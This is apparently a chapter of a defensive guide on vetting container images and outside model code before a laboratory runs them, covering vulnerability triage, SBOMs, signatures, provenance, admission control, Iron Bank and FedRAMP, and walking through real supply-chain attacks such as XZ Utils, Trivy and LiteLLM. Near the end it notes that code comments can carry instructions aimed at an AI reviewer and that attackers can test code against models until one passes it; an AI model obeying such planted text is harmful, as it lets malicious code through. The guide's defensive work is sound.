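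The reviewer is more concerned about one of the 39 flaws with a score of 0.5%. It is in a system program that runs as root regardless of who starts it, so hostile code could use the flaw to gain root inside the container. The evaluation doesn't need the program, so the laboratory deletes it from the image and sets the "no new privileges" option for the container. Meanwhile, the administrator finds that the host's kernel lacks the fix for a flaw that lets local programs gain root. This flaw was not among the 14 kernel CVEs in the scan because the headers in the image came from a newer kernel. The administrator installs the update and restarts the machine.

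These judgements hold only for a run without a network connection. If the laboratory later allows one, outsiders may be able to reach more components, and the reviewer has to go through the remaining 38 flaws and the 20 VEX statements again.

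## Build provenance and malicious packages

The 38 flaws left in the hypothetical image are all reported mistakes. The reviewer also has to check that the cluster runs the image the laboratory examined, and that no attacker altered its packages before they were added to the image. Build provenance, a signed record of what a build system built and from which source, can help with both checks. It helps less when attackers take over the build system, as they did in several of the attacks described below.

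### Digests, signatures and provenance

A digest identifies an image but not its maker. A digital signature identifies the signer, who signs the digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Sigstore, a free set of signing tools and services, avoids long-lived private keys, which attackers can steal. *You Built and Signed Your SBOM. Now What?* (Bisi, 2026) describes Sigstore's three main parts. Cosign signs the image, Fulcio issues a short-lived certificate to a signer who has proved control of an existing account, and Rekor keeps a public log that shows when the signature existed. Attackers can get certificates for their own accounts, so whoever checks a signature has to specify which signer they expect.

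An attestation is a signed statement about a particular file or image. In the in-toto format, which Sigstore's tools support, it contains the item's digest, the type of statement and the statement itself, such as an SBOM or a scan report. CNCF's *Software Supply Chain Best Practices v2* also discusses proof that a required step, such as a test, took place. Registries that follow version 1.1 of the OCI image specification can store attestations next to the image, linked to its digest rather than its tag.

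Provenance is an attestation that lists the source repository and commit, the build system and the main inputs. Its reliability depends on how hard it is to forge. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open industry framework, grades this resistance to forgery in four build levels.

| Build level | What the software's producer has to do | What a forger has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing, as there is no provenance |
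| 1 | Publish provenance with the software | Edit a file |
| 2 | Use a hosted build service that creates and signs the provenance | Attack the service or steal its signing key |
| 3 | Use a service that also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Exploit a flaw in the service itself |

The levels concern how well the service protects its records, so even level 3 provenance can truthfully describe a build from malicious source code.

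A reproducible build gives the same output, bit for bit, whenever someone repeats it from the same inputs. If two organisations build the software separately and get the same digest, a tampered build machine at one of them is very unlikely to have altered it. Few machine-learning images meet this standard, because timestamps and file order vary between builds and many Dockerfiles no longer build at all.

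In the invented example, the laboratory's own build system makes and signs the run image.

| Evidence | What the reviewer learns about the run image | What the reviewer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | The cluster starts the image that the reviewer examined | Who built it, and from what |
| Signature | The laboratory's build system signed this digest | Whether it built the intended source |
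| Provenance | The build used a particular Dockerfile commit, base image and list of packages | Whether those inputs are harmless |
| Reproducible build | A second machine made the same image, so the first one added nothing | Whether the inputs are harmless |

*Module 4.4* from the teaching site KubeDojo notes that a cluster can refuse unsigned images, but this does not help if the signing system signs whatever an attacker builds.

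### How the evidence lapses

If the laboratory's start script refers to the run image by a tag, such as `eval:stable`, and a colleague rebuilds the image and moves the tag, the script will start the new image. The SBOM, scans and signature will still belong to the old one, so the script should refer to the image by its digest.

A matching image digest does not cover anything the job downloads after it starts. The job used to download vocabulary data from a second repository, and the reviewer has already replaced that download with a stored copy. The five model files and the weights are also outside the image, so the start script has to check each file against its recorded hash before loading it.

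Rebuilding an image usually changes its digest even if nobody has edited the Dockerfile, because the new files have new timestamps. It can also install newer packages. If the evaluation script had depended on LiteLLM, a library for calling models from many providers, without pinning its version, a rebuild at noon UTC on 21 October 2026 would have installed a program that steals credentials.

Since the scans, the laboratory has updated the web server package in the invented image and deleted a system program that ran as root, so the image has a new digest. The laboratory has to make a new SBOM and repeat both scans before the evidence covers the image again.

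### Why a vulnerability scan misses a malicious release

When an attacker uploads a malicious release, no advisory exists yet for a scanner to match. According to Stephane Robert's blog, attackers released a malicious version of the scanner Trivy on 19 March 2026, and Trivy's developers withdrew the malicious program that evening. GitHub's advisory followed on 21 March, and the US vulnerability database received the CVE on 23 March.

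Scans are more useful once an advisory exists. An advisory for the malicious LiteLLM releases of 24 March was available by the next day, when Schaumann (2026) posted it to a security mailing list under the title *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. A scanner that uses Python advisories could then find copies of the releases in old images, although the malware had probably already sent out any credentials it could read.

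Malicious releases of trusted packages are harder to avoid than ordinary malware. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the index arrives as new packages, some with names that resemble popular ones. A careful user may notice an odd name, but in the 2026 attacks on LiteLLM and other packages, the malicious releases had the right names and came from the projects' usual pages.

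### Three attacks before 2026

In December 2022 an attacker targeted users of PyTorch's nightly builds, the test versions that its developers publish every day. These builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that one instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* classes this as dependency confusion. Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December also installed the attacker's program, which collected environment variables, SSH keys and files from the home directory and sent them out disguised as DNS lookups. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

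A signature on PyTorch's own package would not have helped, because that package was genuine. Users would have been safe if their installer had rejected every dependency without provenance from PyTorch's build system, but PyPI did not support attestations until 2024. An SBOM listing torchtriton would have quickly shown who needed to replace their keys.

The attack on XZ Utils, a compression library found in most Linux systems, came from inside the project. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to it, became a maintainer and put a backdoor into version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, and then 5.6.1. On some systems the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating logins that were about half a second slow, and published the discovery on 29 March. By then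 the compromised versions had reached test releases of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable releases that most servers use.

Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases, so a valid signature was no evidence that a release was safe. The build script that activated the backdoor was in the release archives but not in the public source repository. Comparing the two, or building directly from the repository, could have exposed it. Neither measure would reliably stop a patient insider, because a maintainer can also commit the script to the repository and hope that nobody reads it closely.

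In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular Python package for detecting objects in images. PyPI later analysed the attack. The attackers got the project's automated build on GitHub to run their commands, and on 4 and 5 December it published two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. The first was available for about 12 hours. Both had valid attestations because the project's own build system had produced the releases. On 7 December the attackers published two more releases, without attestations, using an access token that the project had not revoked. Requiring attestations would have blocked only the second pair. The public signing log still helped investigators work out how the first pair was produced.

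### Trivy and LiteLLM in 2026

Laboratories run security scanners on software they don't trust, often in build systems that hold passwords. Mandiant's *Proactive Defense* (2026) lists scanners among the tools that attackers target because those tools have elevated privileges in build systems.

The attack on Trivy began in late February 2026. According to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, which owns Trivy, attackers stole an access token through a misconfigured build. The developers replaced their credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining access to release a malicious version of the program, 0.69.4, which was available for about three hours and 20 minutes.

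The attackers also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. Projects that referred to one of these tags ran the new code without changing anything themselves. The malware read passwords from the build machine's memory, then ran the normal scan so the output looked right. This lasted about 12 hours. The attackers had copied the author names, dates and messages of the original commits, and GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the altered tags. Projects that referred to trivy-action by full commit hash were safe. The forged commits also lacked the original signatures, so checking for signatures would have caught them.

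The attackers returned on 22 March and published two more malicious images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned anyone who had pulled the affected images, including the one tagged "latest", between 19 March and early 23 March.

LiteLLM was one of the victims. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, its chief executive and chief technology officer, explain that their build system ran a Trivy dependency without a fixed version, in an environment that also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The attackers stole these passwords and used them to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI on 24 March. The Mozilla.ai article *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) treats the case as a mismatch between the distributed package and the source code.

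Dholakia and Jaff write that the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI puts the time from upload to quarantine at two hours and 32 minutes, which is more reliable because PyPI did the quarantining. The malicious versions were downloaded over 119,000 times in that period, and automated systems probably account for many of the downloads. Based on the usual download rate, PyPI estimates that roughly 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest.

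Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how the same campaign reached Checkmarx's scanner KICS and the Python package Telnyx. PyPI quarantined the Telnyx releases after three hours and 42 minutes. In August the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive of data stolen in the March LiteLLM attack to 2,488 company domains.

LiteLLM then strengthened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed images, a publishing account tied to one office laptop, and PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replace stored passwords with short-lived tokens. On 21 October attackers got past all of these.

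*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file and noted that they had to revoke the key, but never revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter an internal tool and take a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker pointed the release system at another repository, Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs by one hyphen from the real BerriAI/litellm. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule that week, so the attacker could start the release with one engineer's stolen token and approve it with another's. The release system then built and signed the malicious version, 1.107.0.

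The malicious LiteLLM release stayed on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters, and on Docker's registry for about two and a half hours, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The malware was in files that Python reads at startup, so it ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

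The signature on the container image was valid, but its build records listed the look-alike repository as the source. Software that compared that entry with the expected name would have rejected the image, though someone reading the record could easily have missed the hyphen. An attacker with an owner's token could also have tried to put the malware into the real repository, where this check would not have found it.

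Other attacks in 2026 followed a similar pattern. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026) describes 639 malicious versions of 323 JavaScript packages that appeared within one hour on 19 May, some with fake-looking provenance signatures. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that attackers put a credential-stealing program into MemTensor packages on npm and PyPI in September.

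The table shows what each kind of evidence would probably have done for a laboratory that used it on the day. A vulnerability scan would not have helped in any of these cases.

| Attack | Time available | SBOM | Signature check | Provenance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | About 5 days | Shortened the response | Nothing | Prevented it, if required for every dependency |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | 34 days | Shortened the response | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone compared the archive with the source |
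| Ultralytics, first two releases, 2024 | About 12 hours for the first | Shortened the response | Nothing | Nothing |
| Trivy program, March 2026 | 3 h 20 min | Little, as few SBOMs list scanners | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| trivy-action tags, March 2026 | About 12 hours | Little, for the same reason | Prevented it, if it covered commits | Nothing |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | Shortened the response | Prevented it, had the project signed its releases | Prevented it, had the project published provenance |
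| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 1 h 45 min on PyPI | Shortened the response | Nothing | Prevented it, if software compared the source repository |

Signature and provenance checks would probably have found nothing wrong with the Trivy program, because the project's own release automation published it and any signature or provenance from that automation would have looked normal.

### Do SBOMs fail against these attacks?

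Javier Martinez of Sysdig, a container security company, argued on 24 September 2026 that SBOMs are failing to stop supply-chain attacks. In Bisi's summary, signing tools are still awkward to use, a producer's SBOM may be wrong, stored scans soon go out of date as new vulnerabilities are found, and a trusted insider can add malicious code that no scanner recognises. Martinez compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients, which does not prove that food is free of salmonella. The cases above support this. For example, the malicious LiteLLM release would have appeared in an SBOM as LiteLLM, with the right producer and a plausible version.

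Bisi agrees with the argument but sees the benefit of SBOMs in incident response. In ITPro's *Does your business need a software bill of materials?*, Sysdig's own strategist Crystal Morin also values SBOMs for finding affected software quickly. A researcher in SecurityWeek's *Are SBOMs Failing?* blames how organisations use SBOM data rather than the data itself.

The two positions are compatible, but the second is slightly overstated. An SBOM of the run image would not have listed Trivy, which ran in the build system, or a copy of LiteLLM that a researcher installed by hand in a running container. Attackers were also testing credentials within hours, so a laboratory that searched its SBOMs the next morning would have been too late to prevent the first misuse, though it would have known which credentials to replace. Bisi advises keeping one copy of each SBOM with its image and another in a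 searchable inventory. A small laboratory can start with a shared folder, as long as someone on call knows how to search it.

### A waiting period for new versions

A laboratory can avoid many malicious releases by refusing any version published within the last few days. The Python installers pip and uv both support this, and PyPI gives three days as an example. In the 2026 cases above, PyPI removed the malicious Python releases within four hours. Aqua Security reports that its commercial version of Trivy escaped the attack because it lags behind the free one and each update is reviewed first.

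Waiting three days before installing new releases would not have protected everyone from the PyTorch attack, which lasted about five days, and would not have stopped the XZ Utils attack. It would also have failed against the altered trivy-action tags if the laboratory had judged their age by commit dates, because the attackers forged those dates. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious JavaScript packages from a campaign that began in August 2023.

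Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. CISA gives federal agencies three days to repair some flaws, so a strict wait can leave a laboratory exposed to attacks already under way. PyPI recommends pairing the delay with vulnerability scanning, and notes that the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the delay for security updates by default. Automatic updates spread malicious releases in 2025, according to a ReversingLabs study in Help Net Security's *Open-source attacks move through normal development workflows* (2026), so someone should review each update that skips the delay.

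Users sometimes catch malware by installing it, so if everyone waits, there may be nobody left to notice it that way. PyPI received 13 user reports about the March LiteLLM releases, which people noticed because a bug in the malware crashed their machines, according to Trend Micro (2026). But security companies examine new releases whether or not anyone installs them, so a laboratory that waits still benefits. In October several of these companies spotted the malicious version within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026).

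### Lock files and internal mirrors

A lock file can record the hash of each package's archive as well as its version. An installer that enforces the hashes rejects any archive that differs from the one the developers locked, even if the name and version match. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, which many researchers use to record an environment, saves versions without hashes. Pinning helped in March. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* reproduces LiteLLM's statement that users of its official Docker image were unaffected because that image pinned its dependencies.

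A lock file only preserves the choice someone made when creating it. A researcher who generated one at noon UTC on 21 October, with no waiting period, could have locked in the malicious release along with its correct hash. Checking the lock file against known good hashes can help. After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed hashes of the releases that the company had audited.

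An internal mirror is a package server that the laboratory runs. Jobs install from it and cannot reach PyPI, so the laboratory can apply the waiting period and the checks in one place. A mirror that automatically fetches any requested package will also fetch malicious ones, and it may keep serving them after PyPI has removed them. It also has to serve private package names only from the laboratory's own store, or an attacker can repeat the PyTorch attack. Mirrors take work to maintain, and researchers who wait days for a package may look for a way around them.

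### Behavioural analysis

An analyst can watch what software does instead of comparing names and versions. The analyst installs and runs the package on an isolated machine, records the files it opens and the addresses it contacts, and investigates anything that doesn't fit its purpose, such as a compression library reading SSH keys. Security companies do this for public packages at scale and also analyze the code automatically.

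Some malware acts only under certain conditions. The XZ backdoor was active only in certain builds of certain Linux systems. Trivy's malware checked whether it was on a developer's machine before installing a component that would survive a restart. The October LiteLLM release also checked a file on GitHub for further instructions, and that file was empty when the security company Socket looked. A test that finds no malicious behavior is therefore modest evidence that a package is safe. The evidence is stronger if the test machine resembles the real one and holds fake credentials for malware to steal.

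A laboratory should treat scanners as cautiously as the software they examine, pinning each one by digest and running it without access to cloud credentials or the passwords used to publish software. A scanner needs network access only to update its vulnerability database, which a separate job can do. Dholakia and Jaff describe a similar plan at LiteLLM to run tests, scans and releases in separate environments.

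In the invented example, the laboratory builds from a mirror that holds back new packages for seven days, and the installer enforces a lock file with hashes. The fixed version of the web server package is two days old. The reviewer makes an exception for it after checking that its provenance lists the project's real repository and reading the 60 lines of changes since the previous version. The start script now contains the image's new digest and the hashes of the five model files and the weights.

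The laboratory then runs the evaluation once in the restricted container, with a fake storage credential in a file and a log of every attempted connection. Nothing opens the file, and the log shows one blocked attempt to connect to an outside address. The attempt came from a library that reports usage statistics to its developers, and the reviewer finds the setting that turns this reporting off.

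## Reviewing the evidence before lifting restrictions

In a pre-run review, a named person decides how much access the code should get next, based on stated evidence about one exact set of files. A restricted run whose log shows nothing suspicious is not enough to decide this. Quick automatic checks come first, so that nobody spends time reading code from an image with the wrong signature.

### The review step by step

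A stop keeps the code under its current restrictions until someone fixes or explains the result. The laboratory doesn't have to abandon the code.

| Step | Question | Result that stops the review |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the digest | Which exact image, weights and scripts will run? | The start script refers to a tag or an unhashed file |
| Check signature and provenance | Did the expected builder make the image from the expected source? | An unexpected signer or source repository |
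| Check the SBOM against the image | Does the list match what is there? | Packages or programs that nobody can explain |
| Scan afresh | Which flaws are known today? | A failed scan, a missed test package or a finding in the KEV catalogue |
| Triage the findings | Which flaws matter with this much access? | A usable flaw with neither a fix nor a working limit |
| Inspect the custom code | What does the publisher's code do? | An unread file, or a connection or command without a clear purpose |
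| Verify the runtime settings | Do the limits work on the machine that will run the job? | A forbidden attempt that succeeds |
| Observe a restricted run | Does the code behave as the reviewer expects? | An unexplained connection, or any use of a planted credential |
| Decide and record | Who accepts the remaining risk, and until when? | No named person or no expiry date |

Publishers often offer versions of an image for several processor types under one name. The name then refers to a list, and the list and each image on it have their own digests. An SBOM or scan normally covers one image, so the reviewer should record the digest of the image that the cluster will start.

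Many research images have no signature, but a review can still proceed if the laboratory rebuilds the image from source on its own build system and signs the result. A signature from an unexpected signer is worse than a missing one, because someone may have chosen the name to deceive. If the laboratory can neither verify nor rebuild an image, it is sensible to keep that image in restricted runs.

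FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), a set of rules for cloud services used by US agencies, requires providers to treat any failure of their detection process as a vulnerability. A laboratory can likewise log a crashed scan as an open finding.

For triage, Iron Bank's *Justifications* offers a ready vocabulary. Iron Bank is the US Defense Department's collection of hardened images, and its contributors explain each finding with one of ten labels. Three of them are easy to confuse:

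- "False positive" means that the scanner matched the wrong thing. In one case it matched a JavaScript package called cookie with a flaw in a Rust package.
- "Not vulnerable" means that the flawed code is there but nobody can exploit it in this application. The image-building tool Kaniko, for example, includes a library with a flaw in its SSH server code but never runs an SSH server.
- "Mitigated" means that someone took an active step, such as changing a setting, to reduce the risk.

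A false positive is still a false positive when the code gets more access, but the reviewer has to reread the other two explanations every time the laboratory loosens a restriction.

MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting head of vulnerability management, said in a talk on 28 October 2026 that most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored, that he needs proof before telling anyone to act, and that agencies should concentrate on internet-facing systems. His demand for proof suits a pre-run review better than his focus on internet-facing systems, because the stranger's code is already inside the system. Gazlay also said that his team had used a frontier AI model to turn a minor denial-of-service flaw into one that lets an attacker run code. This is a single anecdote with few details, but it is a reason not to dismiss a finding just because its severity score is low.

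The observed run should cover everything the researcher plans to do, including saving a checkpoint and loading it again. A reviewer learns almost nothing from a run that stops after a minute because a file is missing.

The run's output also needs checking. If the code writes a pickle checkpoint or a script to the output folder, and a researcher later loads or runs that file in an ordinary session, the publisher's code executes with the researcher's full access. The laboratory can avoid this by taking only plain formats, such as text, tables of numbers and safetensors files, out of restricted runs.

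The researcher who wants the results should not decide alone. The record of the decision should contain the image digest, the hashes of all files outside the image, the access granted, the scan records, each accepted finding with its reason, the name of the person who decided, and the expiry date.

### Admission control and policy as code

A review is of little use if a researcher can start a different image the next day. In Kubernetes, every request to start a container goes to a central program, the API server. After the API server checks that the user is allowed to make the request, a step called admission control can change or reject it. Administrators can use the built-in checks, add their own rules, or have the API server call a separate program, known as a webhook.

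Kubernetes' built-in "restricted" profile rejects containers that run as root, keep unneeded capabilities or lack a seccomp filter. It does not require a read-only filesystem or limit outgoing traffic, so the laboratory has to add those limits itself. Checking an image's signature requires an additional program.

Policy as code means keeping such rules in files that a program evaluates. Every change to a rule then has an author and a date, and administrators can test it before it takes effect. In *From Containers to Models*, Patel, an engineer at Broadcom, recommends Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose rule engine, for enforcing approved base images and registries, fixed package versions, permitted model sources and required signatures. Patel wants the same rules for models as for container images, and reports from experience that such rules lead to fewer incidents, but gives no figures.

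For research model code, a useful set of rules is short. The API server rejects a job unless the request

- names the image by a digest on the approved list,
- asks for no more access than the approval allows,
- uses the approved start command, and
- arrives before the approval expires.

Admission control has several gaps. It checks a request only when a job starts, so a job whose approval expires while it is running will continue unless it also has a time limit. It does not check the contents of scripts on shared storage, so a small start program inside the image has to check their hashes before running them. A user with permission to open a shell in a running container can install whatever the network allows. If the webhook stops working, Kubernetes either rejects or allows all the requests the webhook should have checked, depending on a setting. Rejecting them is the right choice for outside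 code, even though it will sometimes delay harmless jobs.

Admission control also covers only containers started through Kubernetes. Many research clusters instead use Slurm, a job scheduler, which can run a site's own checks when a user submits a job and again on the machine just before the job starts. But a user with an interactive session may start a second container by hand, which neither check would cover. Network and credential limits therefore have to apply to the whole job.

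Administrators usually introduce new rules in a mode that records violations without blocking anything. A week of records shows which ordinary jobs a rule would have stopped. If researchers first encounter the rules when many of their jobs are rejected, they will look for a way around them.

Software is better than a tired reviewer at comparing digests, verifying signatures, matching repository names letter by letter and checking the KEV catalogue. A person still has to decide whether the named repository deserves trust, whether a supplier's reason for dismissing a flaw holds for this experiment, and whether an odd connection in a log is harmless. Only a person can accept a risk on behalf of the people whose data the job can read.

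### Exceptions and expiry dates

The rules need exceptions because a GPU job must have access to device files that the CIS benchmark would hide, and an urgent fix may be newer than the laboratory's waiting period allows. Patel warns that exceptions can become the norm unnoticed, which happens easily when someone grants them in a chat message.

It is safer to put the exception in the policy file, next to the rule it relaxes. The entry names the rule, the image digest, the reason, any extra limit that compensates for the exception, the person responsible and an end date. After that date the program automatically applies the rule again. Iron Bank advises contributors to include links to the relevant discussions, the version in which they expect a fix, and the chain of packages between them and the fix. The chain is the most useful of the three for Python software, because the reviewer can see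 from it whose release the laboratory is waiting for.

If people keep renewing the same exception, the rule is probably wrong. For device files, for example, it makes more sense to write a rule that permits the listed GPU devices than to renew an exception for every job.

An approval needs an end date because the evidence behind it becomes outdated. A month is a reasonable default for moderate access, but scans should be more frequent, since CISA listed many of 2026's exploited flaws within a week of publication. The laboratory can match its stored SBOMs against new advisories every night and suspend an approval when a KEV entry appears. It should also repeat the affected steps for a changed digest, an update to the host's kernel or GPU driver, or access to new data.

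### Iron Bank

Iron Bank publishes more of its procedure than most reviewers do. Its *Getting Started* lists what contributors must supply. The Dockerfile must build on an image that Iron Bank has already hardened, and it must start the container as a non-root user unless the contributor justifies running as root. Every downloaded file needs a checksum.

According to Iron Bank's *Understanding the Pipeline*, an automated system downloads the listed files, verifies their checksums and builds the image with no network access except to proxies for package indexes such as PyPI. If a build step tries to reach any other address, the build fails. The system then generates SBOMs, scans for known vulnerabilities, malware and insecure settings, and signs the image. For some approved vendors, it skips the build and only scans a finished image, so users of those images don't get the protection of the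 restricted build.

Some of these checks do not block publication. Faults in the Dockerfile only produce warnings, the dependency scan cannot make the process fail, and the list of unexplained vulnerabilities is for information only. This approach dates from May 2022, when Iron Bank decided to get security fixes to users faster. According to Iron Bank's *ABC/ORAs*, contributors may now publish an update before justifying its scan findings. An image that fails the criteria is labeled "Non-Compliant" but stays in the registry.

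Iron Bank's *Acceptance Baseline Criteria* gives the limits.

| Severity | Time to justify a finding | Time to fix or mitigate it | Findings tolerated | Age of CVE tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 days | 15 days | 1 | 3 months |
| High | 10 days | 35 days | 4 | 6 months |
| Medium | 30 days | 180 days | No limit given | No limit given |
| Low | 60 days | 360 days | No limit given | No limit given |

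The deadlines for serious flaws seem to have become shorter. Iron Bank's *ABC/ORAs Update*, an undated post from after May 2022, allowed 45 days for critical findings and 90 for high ones. Machine-learning images would have difficulty meeting these limits, because deleting unused files tends to leave most of their critical CVEs in place. To pass, contributors would have to update the packages or justify most of the findings.

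People make the final decisions. Contributors write the justifications, and cybersecurity engineers on Iron Bank's Container Hardening Team review them. A "verified" image has passed this independent review, while "unverified" means only that the team has not yet reviewed the image. A laboratory that takes a base image from Iron Bank should therefore check the image's status rather than rely on the Iron Bank name. Even for a verified image, Iron Bank's *Overview* says that each program must obtain its own authorisation for the environment in which the container runs.

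### FedRAMP

FedRAMP certifies cloud services for US federal agencies. FedRAMP (2021) permits only hardened container images that the provider has scanned within the past 30 days. Providers must patch by replacing the image, never by changing a running container. The automated system that deploys containers must be able to stop those that break the rules. An independent assessor checks the provider's hardening process but not every container, and the agency's authorising official must approve any alternative arrangement.

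FedRAMP is replacing monthly scanning with continuous checks. FedRAMP (2026) said in a June notice that the legacy process, which most certified services follow, is insufficient under CISA's new directive. The new rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, about six months earlier than planned. After 7 March 2027, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of services that don't follow them. The notice does not mention the 2021 container rules, so providers should ask which parts still apply.

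Under the new rules, the provider estimates how badly agencies would be affected if attackers exploited a flaw, on a scale from N1 to N5. It also judges whether attackers could probably exploit the flaw and whether data from the internet can reach it. Deadlines depend on these assessments and on the service's certification class, from A (loosest) to D (strictest). The table shows the deadlines for the highest impact rating.

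| Flaw rated N5 | Classes A and B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably exploitable and reachable from the internet | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| Probably exploitable but not reachable from the internet | 8 days | 4 days | 1 day |
| Probably not exploitable | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |

A provider can meet these deadlines without a full repair by reducing the flaw's possible impact enough to lower its rating, for instance by blocking the data that triggers it. For KEV entries, however, FedRAMP expects providers to repair the flaw by CISA's date even if a mitigation fully works, and not to deploy new machines or containers that have such a flaw.

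A laboratory could borrow two rules from FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026). The first counts a flaw as reachable from the internet if data from the internet can trigger it, even when the affected machine accepts no outside connections. A weight file from a model hub is such data. The second requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence to the contrary. Under CISA's table, a laboratory that made the same assumption would have 60 days to fix a flaw that isn't in the KEV catalogue, instead of leaving it until the next upgrade.

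FedRAMP's handling of exceptions is weaker. After 192 days, a provider has to record an unrepaired flaw as an "accepted vulnerability" and explain why. FedRAMP suggests that agencies generally need to look at accepted flaws only when the provider adds them or when an agency updates its risk assessment. An acceptance can therefore last for years, which may be tolerable for a stable service but not for research code, because it changes too often.

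Companies that say they lack the staff have resisted short deadlines for fixing flaws. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to the government (SC Media, *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies*, 2026). A research laboratory has an easier option, since it can leave the flaw unrepaired and keep the job offline.

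### Nvidia, trusted research environments and model developers

AI Enterprise, Nvidia's commercial software collection, is closer to research model code. Nvidia says an automated check blocks the release of software that fails its security requirements, and that it is still extending this check across the collection. It also says staff review each container's SBOM before release and customers can download it. Nvidia signs all container images in its public catalogue and has begun to sign models. A model signature can cover the supporting code as well as the weights, so it could protect the Python files that an SBOM often omits.

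Nvidia's description gives no thresholds or deadlines, so an outsider can't tell how many critical flaws an image may have and still pass. Customers can verify the signature and scan the image themselves, but they have to trust the check itself.

| Review | Evidence before use | Deadline for serious flaws | Limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Bank | Controlled build, SBOM, scans, signature | 15 days (critical), 35 days (high) | 1 critical and 4 high findings | Container Hardening Team, then the program that runs the image |
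| FedRAMP, 2021 | Hardened image, scan less than 30 days old | Not in the container rules | No unscanned or general-purpose images | Independent assessor and the agency's official |
| FedRAMP, from 7 December 2026 | Continuous detection, evaluated findings | 12 hours to 32 days for N5 flaws | No new deployments with KEV entries | The provider, with reports to FedRAMP and agencies |
| Nvidia | SBOM review, automated check, signature | Not given | Not given | Nvidia |

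None of the four reviews is designed for a stranger's script that will run next to private data. Trusted research environments are closer to this case. They let approved researchers analyse sensitive records on a secure system without taking copies away. They typically block the internet, bring in outside software through a controlled channel, and have staff check results before release. On OpenSAFELY, an English platform for health records, researchers write their code against dummy data. The platform then runs it on the real records, and the researchers see only results that trained checkers have released. The code can therefore be new and fairly obscure, because its author never gets the records and a person checks the results.

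Checking results usually catches a table that identifies a patient, but it often misses data that malicious code has hidden in harmless-looking numbers. The checkers therefore also depend on knowing who wrote the code, and a laboratory testing a model from strangers can't rely on that.

A 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, a US research organisation, defines five levels of protection according to the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. Its advice includes keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access to them. By the same reasoning, a laboratory should treat an unrestricted job as equivalent to another person with access to every weight file the job can open.

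Because model weights are large files, some developers also make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it does this and that two people have to authorise access to the weights. Suppose a laboratory's model takes up 500 GB and an evaluation sends out a few megabytes of results. A cap of 1 GB a day would hardly affect the evaluation, but copying the model out would take 500 days. The cap would not stop someone from sending out a password, which fits in a single small message.

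### Code that changes every hour

All these reviews depend on the software staying the same for a while. A researcher developing an experiment may change the script every hour, and an AI agent may change it every few minutes. The laboratory can review every change, or approve the environment once and keep limits on any code that runs inside it.

Reviewing every change takes too much time for most research. If a researcher makes 40 changes a week and each takes another person 15 minutes to read, reviewing that one researcher's work takes ten hours a week. Reviewers under that pressure soon approve changes without reading them properly. Small changes that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. For example, one change might read a file into a variable, and another, days later, might add that variable to a usage report.

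AI systems could do much of the reading. Lawrence (2026), in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*, describes a US Army plan to vet vendors' code with AI in an isolated environment before admitting it to the Army's network. The isolation matters because the code may attack the reviewer. A comment could contain instructions meant for the reviewing model, and an attacker can test malicious code against similar models until one of them passes it. A clean AI review is therefore better evidence that code is free of careless mistakes than that it is free of deliberate attacks. This kind of review also suits vendors' occasional releases better than research scripts, which may be out of date before the report on them is ready.

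Approving the environment is the better default. The laboratory reviews the image, runtime settings, permitted addresses and data once, and the researcher can then change the script without another review, because the limits don't depend on what the script contains. If scripts are kept outside the image, most changes don't require a new one. Adding a package does, but an automated build with fresh scans can handle that without a long delay.

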